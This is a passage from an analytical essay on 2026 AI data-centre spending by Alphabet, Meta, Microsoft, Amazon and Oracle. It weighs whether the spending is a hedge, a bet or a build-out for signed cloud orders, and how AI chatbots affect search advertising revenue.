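Pichai also talks about much more than protecting Search. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said that the AI build-out was moving "10 times faster" than earlier industrial revolutions and that he expected AI to transform "every sector, every workflow", Fortune reported. All three men are describing growth, including Jassy, who claims that AI will permanently change Amazon's size.

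Executives have good reasons to sound ambitious, since they need to recruit researchers and keep investors interested. Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" could also simply be an advertising company's next product. On the July call he described agents that would help people with their health, relationships and finances, partly through messaging apps that Meta already owns.

Meta's spending is better evidence. The company is moving investment to AI from Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality division. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in May 2026 managers showed the board forecasts in which advertising could not cover the company's plans, so Meta would need hundreds of billions of dollars from outside over the following years. That makes the spending hard to call a hedge, because the business it is meant to protect can't pay for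 it.

### Founders who can't be outvoted

Even if Meta's other shareholders objected to a risk this large, they couldn't outvote Zuckerberg. He owns about 13.4% of the company but controls 60.6% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He can elect the entire board by himself (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). A shareholder proposal would phase out the extra votes, perhaps over seven years (PRI, *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*), but it can't pass if Zuckerberg votes against it.

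Selling ordinary shares to pay for data centres would gradually weaken Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta. He told a committee of directors that he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power. The negotiations took eight months and 33 committee meetings, and at one point the directors discussed resigning. The two sides agreed on a new class of non-voting shares, which Meta will distribute to all its shareholders in January 2027. *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) points out that Meta will then be able to use new shares to raise cash, buy companies or recruit AI researchers while Zuckerberg keeps control.

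Gerut reports that Meta could already have raised about $700 billion by selling shares before Zuckerberg lost his majority of the votes. The new non-voting shares remove that limit and let his ownership fall without reducing his control. If Meta sold non-voting shares equal to a tenth of its existing shares, his stake would fall from 13.4% to 12.2%, but he would still have 60.6% of the votes.

Zuckerberg has good reason to be careful, because he would lose about $27 billion if Meta lost $200 billion of its value. The danger for other shareholders is that he may want something they don't, such as being the person who builds superintelligence, and would accept a poor return to get it.

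Reality Labs shows how long Meta can keep funding an unprofitable project. The division lost $4.1 billion on revenue of $443 million in the third quarter of 2026, and 杨 reports that Meta expects it to lose $18–19 billion in the full year and about $15 billion in 2027. Meta is now cutting back, so Zuckerberg does sometimes change his mind, but he has been able to choose when. Meta's planned capex for 2026 is more than seven times the division's expected loss that year.

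Founder control can't explain the whole boom. Extra votes may help a founder continue with a bet after other shareholders have lost patience, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also hold most of its ten-vote shares. But Amazon and Microsoft have no such shares and are making similar decisions, and Amazon plans to spend more than any other company.

### The hopeful version

Some people who see the spending as a bet think it is a good one. If AI can do a substantial part of the work that businesses now pay people to do, the market for it could be far larger than the market for advertising.

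A bet like this can be worth making even if it will probably fail. Suppose that spending $300 billion gives a company a 20% chance of building a new business worth $2,500 billion, as much as the core business in the hedge example. The average payoff is $500 billion, more than the $300 billion spent, although the company loses its money four times out of five. With a 12% chance of success, the bet would break even on average.

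The values of the bet and the hedge add together. If the same data centres cut the chance of disruption by 12 percentage points, that protection is worth $150 billion. A 6% chance of the new business is worth another $150 billion. Together they justify spending $300 billion, which neither would alone. So even if defence is too weak a reason to explain the spending by itself, it may still be part of the explanation.

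Google Cloud provides the best evidence for the hopeful version. Its revenue grew by 82% in the second quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and by 103% in the third. Its operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion in a year, Xinhua reports. Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, told clients that these results mattered more than slower growth in Search. Another analyst, Luke Lango, thought Alphabet's problem was "how do we pay for it" rather than "nobody wants it", Gerut reports.

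A rough calculation supports them. Google Cloud's extra operating income is about $30 billion a year at the current rate. Alphabet spent $132 billion on capex in the four quarters before the latest one, so it gained about 23 cents of yearly operating income for every dollar it invested, which would be an excellent return if it lasted.

The calculation probably makes the spending look better than it is, because depreciation does not yet include many of the newest servers, and some of Cloud's growth came from selling Google's own AI chips to customers, which is a different business from renting out data centres. However, the calculation also leaves out any benefit the spending brought to Search or YouTube.

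Meta has less to show so far. In July, Zuckerberg and Li reported that more than a million businesses were using Meta's AI agents every week, and that 60% more people were using its assistant each day than before Meta rebuilt it around a new model. People clearly want to use these products, but Meta's apps made only about $1.1 billion outside advertising in the third quarter of 2026, including revenue from older services such as paid WhatsApp messages. AI has improved Meta's advertising, which is a real return, but it has not yet opened a market larger than advertising.

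Zuckerberg thinks that will take time. He plans to make Muse, Meta's personal agent, use compute ten times as efficiently within a year, and hopes for large profits within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026). If servers last five years, those Meta bought in 2026 may be near the end of their useful lives by the time Meta earns those profits.

### A leveraged buyout of the future

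In a leveraged buyout, an investor buys a company mostly with borrowed money and uses the company's own cash to repay the loans. The investor does well if the cash arrives on schedule, but if it arrives late, the lenders can take over the company even when its business is sound.

In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach (2026) compares the hyperscalers' spending to a leveraged buyout of the future. The companies pay enormous sums now, accept little or no free cash flow for 18 to 36 months, and rely on AI revenue to make up for it. The plan fails if the revenue is too small, raising money becomes more expensive, or success takes longer than the financing allows. The hyperscalers fund the spending mostly with shareholders' money and operating cash flow, where a buyout would use loans.

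Dubach estimates how much AI would have to earn. If $175 billion of Alphabet's capex lasts five years, depreciation is $35 billion a year, and a 10% return for investors adds $17.5 billion. This overstates the annual cost because it treats buildings as though they wore out as fast as servers. For planned spending of $200 billion, with the same mix of assets and lifetimes as Marlow's data centre, depreciation is $28 billion and the return is $20 billion. Alphabet's 2026 purchases would therefore have to bring in about $48 billion in their first full year, after running costs but before depreciation. If it spends $300 billion in 2027, the two years' purchases together would have to bring in nearly $120 billion a year.

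Rough estimates put direct AI revenue at $40–60 billion in 2025, compared with about $300 billion of AI capex. Dubach thought revenue might reach $80–120 billion in 2026 and capex $450 billion, and wrote, "I don't see a sustainable business at that ratio".

That revenue forecast now looks too low. Google Cloud's annualised revenue has grown by about $62 billion in the past year, more than the increase Dubach expected for the whole industry. Not all of that growth comes from AI, but Xinhua names demand for AI infrastructure and services as the main cause. The ratio is also less alarming than it looks, because it compares one year's revenue with the cost of equipment that should earn money for several years.

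The worry about timing is more serious. Dubach cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that AI would bring in $1.2 trillion a year even if people adopted it very quickly, which is less than the $2 trillion the spending needs to break even. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also found that the cost of running a model of a given ability typically fell fifty-fold in a year. Cheaper AI should attract more customers, but companies have to recover the cost of a server before newer machines can do the same work for much less. Dubach suggests that they may have 18 months to do this instead of 36.

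The builders of the internet's fibre-optic networks had this problem in the 1990s. They believed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. It was actually doubling about once a year. That was still very fast growth, but by 2001 only 5% of the installed capacity was in use. Demand did eventually fill the networks, but it took about a decade, and by then several dozen companies had gone bankrupt and the builders had lost their investors' money.

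However, the comparison with a buyout leaves out the heavy debt that makes buyouts so fragile. If an investor buys a company for $100 million and borrows $70 million of it, a 30% fall in the company's value wipes out the investor's stake. An investor who borrowed only $20 million could survive a fall of almost 80%. Dubach replaces the debt with shareholders' money, which removes much of the danger because shareholders can't demand their money back. In June 2026 Meta had $90.3 billion in cash and securities and $83.7 billion of debt, so it looked very little like a company after a buyout. It would look more like one if it borrowed most of the hundreds of billions of dollars in its spending forecasts.

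Anthropic has no older business to fall back on if its bet on AI fails, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the risk. If he bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion arrived, he said in February 2026, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Dubach observes that the companies outspending Anthropic must think they have found such a hedge. In a sense they have, since Alphabet, for example, can pay for a disappointing data centre with revenue from Search.

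### How much a company would have to lose

If Alphabet's AI spending were wasted, the company probably wouldn't lose its independence or most of its value, as it would after a failed existential bet. Alphabet was worth about $3.8 trillion before its October results, so it would lose about 13% of its value if the $500 billion of purchases it may make in 2026 and 2027 proved worthless. Its shares fell by nearly that much, 12.64%, in a single day after those results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Alphabet is still independent and profitable.

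A harsher test includes the $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's accounts, some of which run beyond 2031, as Rijo notes. If Alphabet had to pay all of it and got nothing useful in return, the combined loss would be about 42% of the company's value, even assuming no overlap with the $500 billion. The shares could fall further because their price also includes hopes for AI, which would disappear. But even coming close to losing most of the company's value would require several extreme assumptions.

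Meta's spending comes closer to endangering the company. Its capex for 2025 and 2026 equals about nine quarters of operating income, excluding the legal settlement. Losing all of it would be painful, but Meta would still have its advertising business. If Meta also borrowed $300 billion at 6% interest and the new data centres earned nothing, the interest would be $18 billion a year, or about a fifth of its operating income. If advertising profits halved at the same time, interest would take about two fifths. Meta could probably still pay, but it would have much less room for another mistake. Because Zuckerberg's votes protect Meta from a hostile takeover, only its creditors could take control against his will.

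Microsoft has had more room to spend than the others. In late 2025 it was on course to spend about 49% of its operating cash flow on capex, compared with 88% at Amazon, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s $600 billion AI bet tests investor patience and market faith*. Both have raised their spending since. If demand for AI computing fell, Microsoft would still have its software subscriptions and Amazon would still have its retail business. Either company could plausibly take a very large loss, but it is hard to imagine either one failing.

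Oracle is the most likely of the five companies to meet the standard. Its database business is much smaller than Google Search or AWS, so a loss that Alphabet could absorb in a year might take Oracle many years to recover from. Whether its spending is an existential bet depends mostly on how much it has borrowed and whether its largest AI customers can pay.

Part of the confusion comes from using "existential" for both the danger of missing out on AI and the danger of overspending on it. In the hedge example, disruption by AI would cost the company $1,250 billion, compared with the $300 billion it might waste on data centres. An executive can believe that missing out would threaten the company's existence and that overspending would not. That belief is a reason to make a very large bet, but it doesn't make the bet itself existential.

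### Pursuing superintelligence with a fallback

A company can sincerely pursue superintelligence and also plan for failure. Zuckerberg has said that Meta could use spare compute in its core business if superintelligence comes late, and supporters of the hedge view take this as evidence that Meta isn't really gambling. But the fallback reduces Meta's potential losses without changing its reason for buying so many servers.

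Suppose Meta buys a server for $100 and could earn back $60 by using it to improve advertising. If advertising were its only aim, Meta shouldn't pay more than $60. The other $40 is a bet on a chance at superintelligence. The purchase is therefore part hedge and part bet, and treating the whole $100 as a bet exaggerates the risk.

The $60 also depends on the number of servers. Meta would use the first spare servers where they improve advertising most, so later ones would add less. If the next batch could earn back only $30 of each $100 spent, the other $70 would be a bet. The fallback may therefore cover a much smaller share of a large programme than of a small one.

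Meta's other possible fallback is to rent out the servers. Zuckerberg said in July 2026, when compute was scarce, that other companies were offering to buy Meta's compute at a significant premium over what it had paid. If AI disappoints everyone, other companies will probably have spare servers too, and the premium will be gone. Meta should still find plenty of customers if only its own research disappoints.

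Somebody also has to decide when to give up on the research and use the fallback. An investor who cares only about returns would switch the servers to advertising or rent them out as soon as that looked more profitable. Zuckerberg might wait longer, and the other shareholders could not make him stop.

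## The case that the companies are building for orders already signed

In July 2026 Alphabet warned investors that its profit margins would shrink slightly in the next quarter because it was renting capacity from other cloud companies. Renting cost more than using its own data centres, S&P Global (2026) reported, but Alphabet didn't have enough of them. A company that had overbuilt would have no reason to rent capacity at a higher cost.

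The third view is that this shortage explains most of the spending. The cloud companies have more demand than they can serve, and their customers have signed contracts for years ahead. On this view, Alphabet is expanding to fill existing orders, rather than hedging or gambling. Hsiao (2026), in *Alphabet 2Q26*, wrote that the company's July results had moved the discussion from whether it could afford its data centres to whether it could build them fast enough.

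Cloud sales are growing faster, which supports this case. Google Cloud's revenue growth rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2026 to 82% in the second and 103% in the third. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the cloud business, puts second-quarter growth at 40% for Microsoft's Azure and 28% for AWS. In the third quarter, Azure grew by 48% (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*) and AWS by 39%. Gerut reports that Google Cloud's operating margin widened to 36.2%, so it doesn't seem to be winning customers by cutting prices.

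Orders have grown even faster than sales. Google Cloud's backlog was $155 billion in the autumn of 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*. It nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 to more than $460 billion, Pichai said on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). By the end of September, Alphabet's total backlog was $567.7 billion. Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion, 73% more than a year earlier, according to Scott (2026) in *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog Signals AI Ambition*.

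In early 2026 Alphabet began including contracts of a year or less in its total of signed orders, so its older totals are not quite comparable. But Google Cloud was earning only about $20 billion a quarter at the time, so short contracts can't account for most of the total's rise of more than $200 billion.

### What a signed order commits the customer to

The bank that rents part of Marlow's data centre agreed to pay $8 million a year for five years, which added $40 million to Marlow's backlog. In many cloud contracts, the customer instead promises to spend a minimum amount over the whole term and pays for computing as it uses it. If the bank had promised $40 million on those terms and used $10 million of computing in the first year, Marlow would record $10 million of revenue and the backlog from the contract would fall to $30 million. If the bank used less than it promised, it would normally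 have to pay the difference by the end of the term. Anything it bought beyond $40 million would become revenue without having been in the backlog.

Signing a contract produces no revenue, so if Marlow finishes its building a year late, the revenue comes late too. Alphabet explains in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the American stock market regulator, that when revenue arrives depends on the length of each contract, its own ability to deliver and when customers use the service. A growing backlog can therefore partly reflect slow construction, because orders pile up when a company can't fill them.

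Alphabet leaves cancellable contracts out of its backlog. If the bank could cancel after two years at no cost, Marlow would, by the same rule, count only $16 million. Even a customer that can't cancel may be unable to pay, and the supplier may then accept a smaller contract rather than sue. Alphabet warned shareholders in the same filing that if customers or partners didn't meet their commitments, it might go unpaid and be left with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy". Companies list many remote risks in such warnings, but this one differs from what Pichai told analysts in 2024, when he said Alphabet could use any surplus elsewhere.

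The length of a contract matters as much as its size. Suppose Marlow spends $20 million on capacity for the bank and $3 million a year on running it. After running costs, the bank's payments leave $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years, so Marlow recovers its money and earns about 8% a year. As long as the bank pays, Marlow earns that return whether AI booms or disappoints.

With a two-year contract, Marlow would recover only $10 million, half of its investment. The other half would be a bet that the bank would renew or that somebody else would want the servers in the third year.

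### How much of the building the orders explain

Alphabet expected to turn about $260 billion, just over half of its June backlog, into revenue within 24 months. That averages about $130 billion a year. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue was already running at $123 billion a year, so the orders signed by June would keep the business only slightly above its present size for two years.

Google Cloud will probably grow much more than that, because it also sells computing outside these contracts and signs new ones every quarter. Alphabet is building for those sales too, although they are only forecast. The $500 billion it may spend in 2026 and 2027 is about twice the book value of the property and equipment it owned at the end of 2025. Some of the new capacity will serve Search and Alphabet's own AI research, and some will serve the half of the backlog that falls due later. Signed orders explain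 a large part of the building, but probably not all of it.

Some of the orders also don't require Alphabet to build a data centre. Google designs its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), and for years customers could only rent them through its cloud. In the second quarter of 2026 it began to record revenue from TPU systems delivered to customers' own buildings. The sums were small at first, and Tunguz notes that Ashkenazi told investors cloud growth had accelerated even without them. But Alphabet's inventory, which consists mainly of TPU hardware for sale and consumer devices, rose from $2.4 billion to $10 billion in six months.

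Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak expects TPU chip sales to bring Google Cloud $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals*. The 2027 figure is more than two thirds of Google Cloud's current annual revenue. He also expects a gross margin of 30%, the share of the price left after the cost of making the product. Google Cloud as a whole currently keeps more than that after paying all its operating costs, so chip sales on this scale would lower its profit per dollar of revenue.

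Selling chips is safer for Alphabet than renting them out in one respect, because Alphabet records the revenue when the buyer takes control of the hardware, and the buyer then bears the risk that it sits idle. Some contracts weaken this protection by including options that Alphabet treats as rights of return. A large chip order is weak evidence of how many data centres Alphabet itself needs.

### Who the customers are

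Much of the hyperscalers' backlog comes from a few companies that develop leading AI models, which makes it riskier than a backlog spread across thousands of unrelated customers.

Amy Hood told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog. That is about $281 billion. The rest of the backlog had grown by 28% in a year, which is healthy but much slower than the growth in OpenAI's part. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. At that rate OpenAI would take seven years to spend $281 billion, so Microsoft is either waiting a long time for the money or counting on OpenAI's payments to rise steeply.

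Oracle depends on OpenAI even more. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of compute from Oracle over about five years. That is roughly $60 billion a year, slightly more than Oracle's revenue in its 2025 financial year. Amazon has a wider range of customers, although OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS in November 2025 and Anthropic is also a large customer.

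| Company | Backlog | What AI labs owe |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677bn (September 2026) | OpenAI about 45% in January 2026 |
| Alphabet | $567.7bn (September 2026) | not published |
| Oracle | $523bn (November 2025) | OpenAI $300bn, as reported, or about 57% |
| Amazon (AWS) | $244bn (December 2025) | OpenAI $38bn, or about 16%; Anthropic's share not published |

Alphabet doesn't publish how much it expects from any one AI lab. But when a backlog grows by more than $200 billion in three months, a few very large contracts are a more likely cause than thousands of ordinary ones. Few companies other than AI labs and hyperscalers buy compute on that scale, and Anthropic already runs its models on Google's chips.

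The orders therefore pass much of the bet on AI to the labs without removing it, because the labs have to find enough customers or investors to pay for what they have promised to buy. Amodei describes this risk from the customer's side when he fears buying compute for $1 trillion of revenue and receiving only $800 billion. Microsoft can leave OpenAI to predict how many people will pay for ChatGPT, but if OpenAI got this wrong and couldn't pay for its orders, Microsoft would be left with the data centres and without the revenue.

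### When a supplier invests in its customer

Cloud companies also own parts of the labs that buy from them. Amazon agreed to invest $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), Anthropic made AWS its main cloud and training partner and committed to using Amazon's Trainium AI chips, so part of Anthropic's capital became revenue for Amazon. Anthropic also raised money from other investors at ever higher valuations, and by February 2026 Amazon's stake was reportedly worth $60.6 billion.

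Grogan sees two dangers when a young company's computing supplier also invests in it. The supplier gains from a bigger computing bill, which an ordinary investor would press the company to keep down. The price the supplier pays for the company's shares also gives later investors a starting point, even if nobody has tested that price independently. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic partly with its own estimates, because Anthropic's shares did not trade on a stock exchange.

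In March 2026 he expected the whole arrangement to collapse, but cloud sales have since accelerated. His point about incentives doesn't depend on that prediction, but it doesn't show that the demand is false.

If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on the cloud company's servers, the $10 billion comes back as revenue. If providing the computing costs $7 billion, the cloud company has in effect paid $7 billion for shares in the lab. That can be a good purchase if the lab uses the computing to build a product that people want, because the shares gain value and the lab can pay its next computing bill with money from customers.

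An AI lab's orders are less secure when its own customers don't cover its computing bill. Suppose a lab spends $20 billion a year on computing. If its customers cover $18 billion and its supplier's investment covers the other $2 billion, the supplier would lose a tenth of the orders by stopping its investment. If the customers cover only $4 billion, it would lose four fifths. The supplier's revenue is the same in both cases, but in the second, most of it depends on the supplier continuing to invest.

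Alphabet's accounts suggest that such recycling is a small part of its orders. It spent $22.1 billion on shares in private companies in the first half of 2026, ten times as much as a year earlier, and has promised one private company another $20 billion if it meets certain targets by 2030. Even if all $42.1 billion returned as cloud orders, it would be about 7% of the backlog. Amazon's $8 billion is also small compared with the $46.5 billion that Anthropic raised in three rounds between March 2025 and February 2026, although other suppliers may have provided some of that money.

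For these two companies, dependence on a few large customers looks like a bigger problem than circular financing. Many of the labs' other investors have nothing to sell them, but they too could stop investing if growth disappointed.

### Crux AI

One order in Alphabet's backlog comes from Crux AI, a company that Alphabet helped to create. Rijo reports that the contract is worth $16.8 billion. Google owns less than half of Crux. Blackstone, an investment firm, agreed to invest $5 billion for a majority stake, with borrowing to bring the total to about $25 billion, according to The Next Web's *Blackstone takes the majority position in Google’s new TPU cloud*. Crux plans to rent out 500 megawatts of Google's chips in 2027, measured by the electricity they draw.

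Ten banks are providing $22 billion of the money, according to BFM Bourse's *Blackstone et Alphabet obtiennent 22 milliards de dollars pour financer Crux AI*. By the end of November 2026, two months after its launch, Crux wanted to borrow up to $29 billion to buy more TPUs, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan*. Crux is borrowing to buy Google's chips, so its contract with Alphabet is probably for those chips.

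The contract is only 3% of Alphabet's backlog, but if it was added in the third quarter, it made up about a third of that quarter's $48 billion increase. Most of the money comes from Blackstone and the banks, so Alphabet is not simply paying itself. Still, an order from Crux shows that investors expect people to rent the chips, which is weaker evidence of demand than an order from a customer who will use them.

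Crux may have found that user. Meta is close to leasing about 375 megawatts for five years, three quarters of the capacity Crux plans for 2027, according to *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026). The lease would be worth tens of billions of dollars, though the terms could still change. If Meta signs, it will pay Crux from its advertising revenue, and Crux can repay the banks. That would make the order much sounder than one from a young lab that had to raise more money to pay for it.

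The same chips would also appear in two orders, Crux's from Alphabet and Meta's from Crux, so anyone who adds up the industry's contracts to measure demand for AI would count those chips twice.

Of the five companies, Meta fits the third view worst. It has few outside customers for compute. Its data centres mainly serve its own advertising system and researchers, and no contract guarantees Meta a return on that internal use. Meta is mostly a buyer in this market, and it is negotiating a separate deal with Google Cloud that could be worth tens of billions of dollars.

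Meta's spending on superintelligence research could therefore appear in Alphabet's accounts as an ordinary signed order. Alphabet would be fairly safe for the length of the contract, because Meta could pay out of its advertising revenue even if the research failed. Whether Meta renewed the contract would depend on how the research had gone.

### Shares in the labs as a hedge

Owning part of an AI lab can also protect a cloud company, and this protection depends little on its data centres. If people stop using Google Search because they prefer Anthropic's Claude, Alphabet loses advertising revenue but its shares in Anthropic become more valuable. Unlike data centres, the shares don't wear out or need electricity, and they help when AI succeeds but another company wins, which is when data centres are least reliable as a hedge.

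The protection is small compared with the business at risk. In June 2026 Alphabet valued most of its private shareholdings at $124.3 billion, the largest part of which was in one unnamed company. That company is most likely Anthropic, since Google is an established investor and Anthropic's valuation had risen from $61.5 billion to $380 billion in the year to February. In the earlier example, disruption by AI destroyed $1,250 billion of a company's core business. Even if all $124.3 billion were in the winning lab, the shares would have to become about eleven times as valuable to make up for that loss.

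Each stake also protects the investor only if that particular AI company wins. Grogan writes that Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by early 2026, and valued its holding of roughly 27% at about $135 billion after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. That holding would do little for Microsoft if Anthropic took its software customers.

The shares have had a much larger effect on reported profits. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet made a net profit of $112.2 billion on operating income of $40.8 billion, mainly because it recorded a $99 billion gain on shares, mostly in the rocket company SpaceX and the unnamed private company. Over the first half of the year, such gains came to $135.9 billion, or 63% of Alphabet's profit before tax.

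Very little of this was cash. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* explains that if a private company sells new shares at a 20% higher valuation, Alphabet may raise the value of its holding by 20%. The increase goes into profit even if Alphabet sells nothing. Its gains on shares it sold in the second quarter were $278 million.

In the third quarter Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings, which the analyst Luke Lango linked to SpaceX. Net profit fell to $26.2 billion, while operating income hardly changed. Most of the difference between the net profit figures in July and October came from the prices of shares in other companies, so those figures are a poor guide to how well the AI spending is going.

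A cloud company's shares in an AI lab gain value if the lab succeeds, but they don't hedge against its failure, which would cost the company the value of its stake and a major customer together. Microsoft is especially exposed, because OpenAI is one of its most valuable investments and the source of nearly half the orders it had in January.

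## Whether AI threatens search and social advertising, and whether the spending protects them

Alphabet's advertising revenue was about $82 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), and Meta's was $63.1 billion. Spending on data centres hedges that revenue only if AI threatens it and the spending reduces the threat.

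### What a chatbot does to a search advertisement

Google auctions the space beside its search results, and advertisers usually pay only when somebody clicks. Say 1,000 people search for running shoes, 50 of them click on an ad, and each click costs the advertiser $1. Google takes in $50. If answering each search costs Google half a cent, it keeps $45.

Now some people ask ChatGPT instead, and Google is left with 900 searches. Some of the remaining users find what they need in an AI answer at the top of the page and never reach the ads, so the share who click falls from 5% to 4%, which makes 36 clicks. An AI answer also costs more to compute than a list of links, perhaps one cent per search. Google takes in $36 and spends $9, which leaves a profit of $27. That is two fifths less profit than before, from a one-tenth drop in searches.

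This was the standard pessimistic case against Google, according to Ojha's *Beat, Build, Bleed*. The optimistic reply is that people tell a chatbot more. Questions in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search, are about three times as long as ordinary searches, according to Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. Someone who asks for marathon shoes for flat feet under $150 shows Google what they are likely to buy, and a shop may pay more for that click. In the earlier example, the price of a click would have to rise from $1 to $1.50 to restore Google's profit to $45.

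### Search revenue through 2025 and 2026

Google opened AI Mode to all American users in May 2025 (Rijo, *Is AI Mode doomed?*, 2026). It also puts AI Overviews, short generated answers, above many ordinary results. Search revenue growth accelerated for most of the following year.

| Quarter | Growth in Google Search revenue on a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 14.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 17% |
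| First quarter of 2026 | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 17% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12% |

The first figure comes from The Register, via Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026), and the last comes from Xinhua. Pichai announced the others to investors in *Q4 earnings call*, *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) and his July remarks.

Google Search revenue growth first eased in the second quarter of 2026, after four quarters of acceleration (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration*). The next drop in growth was much larger. Alphabet's total revenue fell short of forecasts, a shortfall that *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (The Irish Times, 2026) attributed to search.

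Some of the drop in growth came from a harder comparison, because Search had done well in the third quarter of 2025. But revenue also barely rose from the second quarter to the third, from $63.27 billion to $63.35 billion. It had grown by roughly $2.5 billion between the same two quarters of 2025. If Search had kept growing at 17% a year, Alphabet would have taken in about $2.8 billion more in the third quarter.

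The slowdown came from clicks. Rijo found in Alphabet's quarterly filing that paid clicks rose by 8% in the third quarter and the average price per click rose by 4%, which together account for the 12% increase. Clicks rose by 11% over the first nine months of the year, so they must have grown by 12% or 13% in the first half. The average price per click also rose by 4% over the nine months.

Yet Pichai reported that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years. He gave no figure, but if searches had grown by 15%, for example, the average search would have produced about 6% fewer paid clicks than a year earlier. This comparison is rough, because Alphabet's count of paid clicks also includes ads in Gmail, Google Maps and its app store. Still, growth in searches sped up while growth in paid clicks slowed, as the pessimists had predicted.

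### Passed in July, in doubt by October

Three months earlier the optimists seemed to have won. Ojha wrote in July that Search appeared to have passed the test of whether AI would eat into its own revenue. Ojha took the 17% growth for an acceleration, although it had been 19% the quarter before, but the argument didn't depend on that. AI was bringing in more searches, Google was cutting the cost of each AI Mode answer, and advertisers who used its AI tools reportedly got about 15% more sales, or more valuable ones, for a similar return. (Those advertisers had chosen the tools, so they may have been the more skilful ones to begin with.)

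In October Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that AI Mode searches were earning less than ordinary ones, which was one of several reasons search growth had slowed, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, judged all but one of the reasons Google gave temporary.

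Schindler's defence was that most AI Mode searches were incremental, meaning that people would not otherwise have made them. An AI Mode search can reduce revenue only if it replaces an ordinary search, so an extra one can't, even if it earns nothing.

Suppose Google handles 100 searches earning 10 cents each, or $10 in all. AI Mode then adds 12 new searches and replaces 8 ordinary ones, and each of these 20 searches earns 5 cents. Google now handles 112 searches and earns $10.20. It is better off than before, even though it looks alarming on a chart when searches grow by 12% and revenue by only 2%.

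AI Mode adds revenue when its earnings per search, as a percentage of what an ordinary search earns, exceed the percentage of its searches that replace ordinary ones. Here, AI Mode earns 50% as much per search, and 40% of its searches replace ordinary ones. If it earned 3 cents a search instead of 5, Google's revenue would fall to $9.80. Schindler's "majority" means that less than 50% of AI Mode searches replace ordinary ones, but he didn't say how much AI Mode earns per search relative to ordinary search. Abu-Fadel notes that Alphabet has not released enough data to show how quickly the gap might close.

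His two statements are also slightly in tension. If extra searches can't slow revenue, then any part of the slowdown that AI Mode caused presumably came from searches people would have made anyway.

Some of the other evidence against Google is weaker than it looks. Landymore (2026), in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, relays a New York Times interview with Marshall Evans, a marketer who cut a client's search budget from $2,000 a month to $500 and moved the money to Reddit and streaming services, but this example covers only one small client. Landymore also points out that Search has fallen below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time, but this happened because Google Cloud's revenue doubled. If Cloud had not grown, Search would have made up about 57% of revenue, slightly more than a year earlier.

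### ChatGPT, Gemini and the searches worth money

Chatbots are popular enough to be a threat. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, but Alphabet counts them monthly, so OpenAI's products probably get heavier use. Google's AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users by July.

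ChatGPT's growth has not so far reduced the number of Google searches, which was rising at its fastest rate in five years over the same period. People seem to be asking more questions overall. The count may overstate how well Google is doing, though, because someone who asks AI Mode a question and three follow-ups may add four queries to the total, where one search and some reading used to be enough.

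The count also gives every search equal weight, although advertisers pay far more for some than for others. A search for a country's capital earns Google almost nothing, while a search for car insurance can earn a lot. If people took their shopping questions to rival chatbots but kept using Google for trivia, searches could keep rising while revenue fell.

Meta's personal agent, Muse, is an early sign of this. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up in the first six weeks, and about a quarter of them used it on a typical day, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200. Only about 2.5 million people used Muse each day, but shopping searches are the ones whose ads pay for the rest.

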